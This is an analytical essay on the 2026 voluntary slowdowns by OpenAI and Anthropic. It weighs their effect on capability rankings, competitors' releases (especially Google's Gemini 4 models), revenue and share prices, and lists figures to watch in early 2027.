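| 18 August, OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and the largest planned run until 28 August | Sales of existing models and preparations to release Astra |
| 31 August, Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Other training and new releases |
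| By 25 September, OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Work on less capable models |
| 28 September, OpenAI (press report) | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| 30 November, Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model until at least January, and general release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models, and safety work with new ones |

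The six-week delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because its researchers can keep looking for better training methods during it, and a run that starts in January can use whatever they find. The staff transfers could slow the company for longer. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities. The 14-day wait may have no effect until spring, because it starts only when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier.

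### What competitors released

Google had looked weak in the summer. It released three small models on 21 July, but Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) described the company as almost quiet compared with OpenAI and Anthropic. A month later, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) said Google had fallen behind again.

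Google launched four Gemini 4 models within roughly seven weeks of announcing the first. Koray Kavukcuoglu announced that model on 30 September as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and opened it to developers and consumers on 13 October in a second post with the same title (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). A stronger model became generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), and a fast, cheap one followed two days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*). The fourth came in the second half of November (The Free Press Journal, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*).

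Other competitors released less. Meta published a small open model, Muse Glimmer, but Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed another Muse model over safety and security concerns. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 in August and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which newer models were about to supersede. Chinese developers released new models throughout the period, although Zhipu AI reportedly postponed some because it lacked chips.

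| Developer | Released, July to November 2026 | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash (21 July), Argon (13 October), Carbon (10 November), Hydrogen (12 November), Neon (late November) | Argon and Carbon, for 13 days each |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (from 3 September), GPT-6.1 Sol (by 1 October), GPT-6.2 Sol (by late November) | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September), Opus 5.5 (22 September), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (by late November) | New frontier models from 30 November |
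| Meta | Muse Glimmer (10 August) | Another Muse model |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 (12 August) | None known |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (July), Kimi K3.1 Pro (by November) | None known |
| DeepSeek | An experimental V4 Flash (21 August), V4.1 Flash (by late September) | None known |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (by late September) | None known |

Like the others, Google delayed its release of Carbon, though only by 13 days. It gave the model to selected cybersecurity specialists on 28 October so that it could adjust the safeguards before releasing it more widely, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model* (2026).

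### Capability rankings before and after

The research firm Artificial Analysis combines several test results into one score. On 7 September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 53, and by the end of the month Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Moon (2026) reported in *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* that Google's Argon matched Astra when Google announced it and scored one point above GPT-6.1 Sol. Google had caught up with OpenAI's best public model but not with Anthropic's.

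Carbon took first place in late October with a score of 59. Its lead over Opus 5.5 was probably tiny, because a later comparison also gives Opus 5.5 a score of 59. That comparison, which Google supplied and Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol'a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ* reported, gives Neon 61 and GPT-6.2 Sol 57. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* claims only third place overall for Neon. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released before its hold began, scored 65, apparently on the same index. Anthropic was therefore back in front when it announced its November slowdown.

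These scores show who was ahead on a given date better than they show how much anyone improved, because Artificial Analysis changed its method in the autumn. Argon, Google's October flagship, had matched Astra's 53 under the old version but has only 50 in ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen, A Faster AI Model For Everyone* (2026). Hydrogen, a cheap model that Google recommends for everyday work, scored between 51 and 54 on the new version. It had thus passed Argon in 30 days, which is strong evidence that Google's development had not slowed. The ranking also depends on the test. Neon trailed Opus 5.5 on two coding tests and GPT-6.2 Sol on a test of reading charts.

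Chinese developers did not gain ground on this index. In September, Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its best model, about 12 points behind Opus 5.5. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind Fable 5.2. Tighter chip controls and a new version of the index that was slightly harder on Chinese models could have hidden a small benefit to China from the slowdowns, but a large benefit should have narrowed the gap.

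### Revenue, market share and valuation

The financial evidence is weaker. OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $40 billion in mid-August, according to The Business Times, and nearly $70 billion by late September, according to unnamed people quoted by Axios. Growth of about 75% in under seven weeks would be extraordinary for a company that was repeatedly pausing its work, but the two figures may count revenue differently, and OpenAI did not confirm the higher one. A source cited by Reuters put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, before the slowdowns began.

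Without a later revenue figure for Anthropic, nobody can tell which company gained market share. On the midsummer figures, Anthropic had about 62% of the two companies' combined revenue. If OpenAI really reached $70 billion, Anthropic would have needed about $114 billion to keep that share, and with no growth its share would have fallen to 48%.

Investors did not seem alarmed by OpenAI's pauses. The day after the press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up 64% from $852 billion in March. But most of the time since March had passed before the first pause, and $1.4 trillion was the valuation OpenAI hoped to get.

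Anthropic's shares are a more direct test, because they were trading when it announced its delay. Parekh reports that they rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, to $98.85. They had dipped below their IPO price of $83 the week before. The 8% rise implies a price of about $91.50 before the news, so more than half of the recovery had already happened. Still, the shares rose on the day Anthropic promised to train its next model later and release fewer models, when one would expect them to fall if investors thought the delay would be expensive.

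Investors may have driven the rise because they thought six weeks was trivial, believed better security would prevent a costly accident, or expected Amodei's proposed law to restrain competitors. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and investors can welcome an announcement even if the slowdown later loses customers.

### What such short slowdowns can reveal

The pauses were too short to show up on most measures. At the frontier's usual pace on Epoch AI's index, a company that stopped all progress for two weeks would fall about half a point behind, and one that stopped for six weeks would fall 1.6 points behind. Both losses are smaller than the index's margin of error. A company would have to stop completely for about 11 weeks, or work at half speed for five months, to lose three points, the upper end of that margin. As far as anyone outside the companies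 knows, none of the slowdowns up to November came close to that.

The effects of a slowdown also take months to reach the market. Google's timetable is a rough guide. FutureSearch's *gemini 4 general availability date* puts the start of Gemini 4's pretraining at 21 July, and Google opened Argon to the public 12 weeks later. If Anthropic worked as fast, delaying the start of pretraining until early January could push a model's release from mid-February to late March. Nothing that happened in November can therefore show what Anthropic lost through the delay. The lag could easily be longer, as it was for GPT-4, and it is hard to predict. FutureSearch expected the flagship Gemini 4 model in June 2027 and gave only a 10% chance of a release by mid-March, yet Google had released both Argon and Carbon by 10 November.

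The companies also chose when to slow down, so slowing down may be riskier than it looks from these cases. OpenAI restarted its largest run in time for the release of Astra, and Anthropic began its hold just after releasing the model at the top of the index. A company risks little by pausing when it is ahead or has just released something, but a law would also bind it at less convenient times.

The companies' motives matter too, because if a company would have slowed down anyway, what happened afterwards doesn't show the effect of choosing to slow down. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, to keep to its mission. thezvi agrees that it sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times circumstances leave it no choice. Siegler mentions two less flattering explanations for the summer's caution,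 that the companies wanted to control their spending before going public or that they had run out of compute.

There is no clean way to compare the companies that slowed down with similar ones that did not, as an economist normally would. OpenAI and Anthropic both had work on hold in September, Meta was delaying a model, and Google was staging its releases. Chinese companies faced new restrictions in the same months.

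### Followers, leaders or nobody

Google's rise is the best evidence that companies just behind the leaders gain from a slowdown. But Google was already talking about Gemini 4 on 21 July, four weeks before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, so the pause can't have prompted the project. It could have helped Google only by weakening its competition. The most plausible case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI would have released in October, the month Carbon took first place. If Astra would have scored 60 or more, Google owed its lead to OpenAI's decision, but OpenAI has not published a score.

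The other followers, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had the same opportunity as Google, but none of them came near first place. Google had more compute, more money and a new generation of models nearly ready. A slowdown by the leaders may therefore help a well-resourced rival with a model about to launch much more than it helps the rest. Microsoft and Amazon had less need to take advantage of the slowdown. Siegler points out that both invest heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their chief executives have become comfortable letting others lead.

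The view that pacing protects the leading companies has less support. OpenAI and Anthropic remained large and valuable, but both had been growing quickly before they slowed down. The companies also kept competing rather than behaving like a cartel. Google sold Argon and Carbon at half their normal price until the end of November, according to The News International's *Google brings its most powerful AI model to paying subscribers*. Google also previewed a tool that lets Carbon direct a group of other models on one project, weeks after OpenAI paused tool use by its own best models.

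The capability data best fits the view that nothing measurable happened, but supports it only weakly. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on Epoch AI's index in September, 17 points more than GPT-5 had 13 months earlier, so the frontier was still rising at its usual rate or slightly faster. However, OpenAI had done much of the work on Astra before its August pause, and a two-week pause would have been too short to show up in the data anyway.

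### Figures to look for in early 2027

Anthropic's hold on general releases may be the first of these slowdowns to have a measurable effect. If the hold lasted until the end of March and the frontier kept advancing at its usual pace, Anthropic's best public model would lose about 4.7 points relative to the frontier on Epoch AI's index, clearly more than the margin of error. If the hold ended in January, the loss would be too small to detect.

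Anthropic's accounts should show whether customers leave during the hold. As a listed company, it has to publish its revenue and research spending regularly, and these figures would replace the anonymous estimates of 2026. If its revenue fell while Google's AI sales rose, that would suggest that followers gain. If its revenue held steady and its research spending dropped, critics would have better evidence that slowing down is profitable.

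Google's prices offer another test, because the discount on Carbon was due to end on 1 December, the day after Anthropic announced its hold. If customers keep moving to Google at twice the price, they probably want better models, not just cheaper ones. Weekly figures from a service such as OpenRouter could show the change sooner than company accounts, though only for developers who switch models easily.

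The most useful figure would be the date each company finishes its next model, whether or not it releases it. Suppose Anthropic would have finished its next model in early March without the six-week delay. If it finishes in April instead, while Google and OpenAI keep to their schedules, the delay will have set Anthropic back by about the full six weeks. If it still finishes in March, its researchers will have made up the time, and slowing the frontier would take a longer delay.
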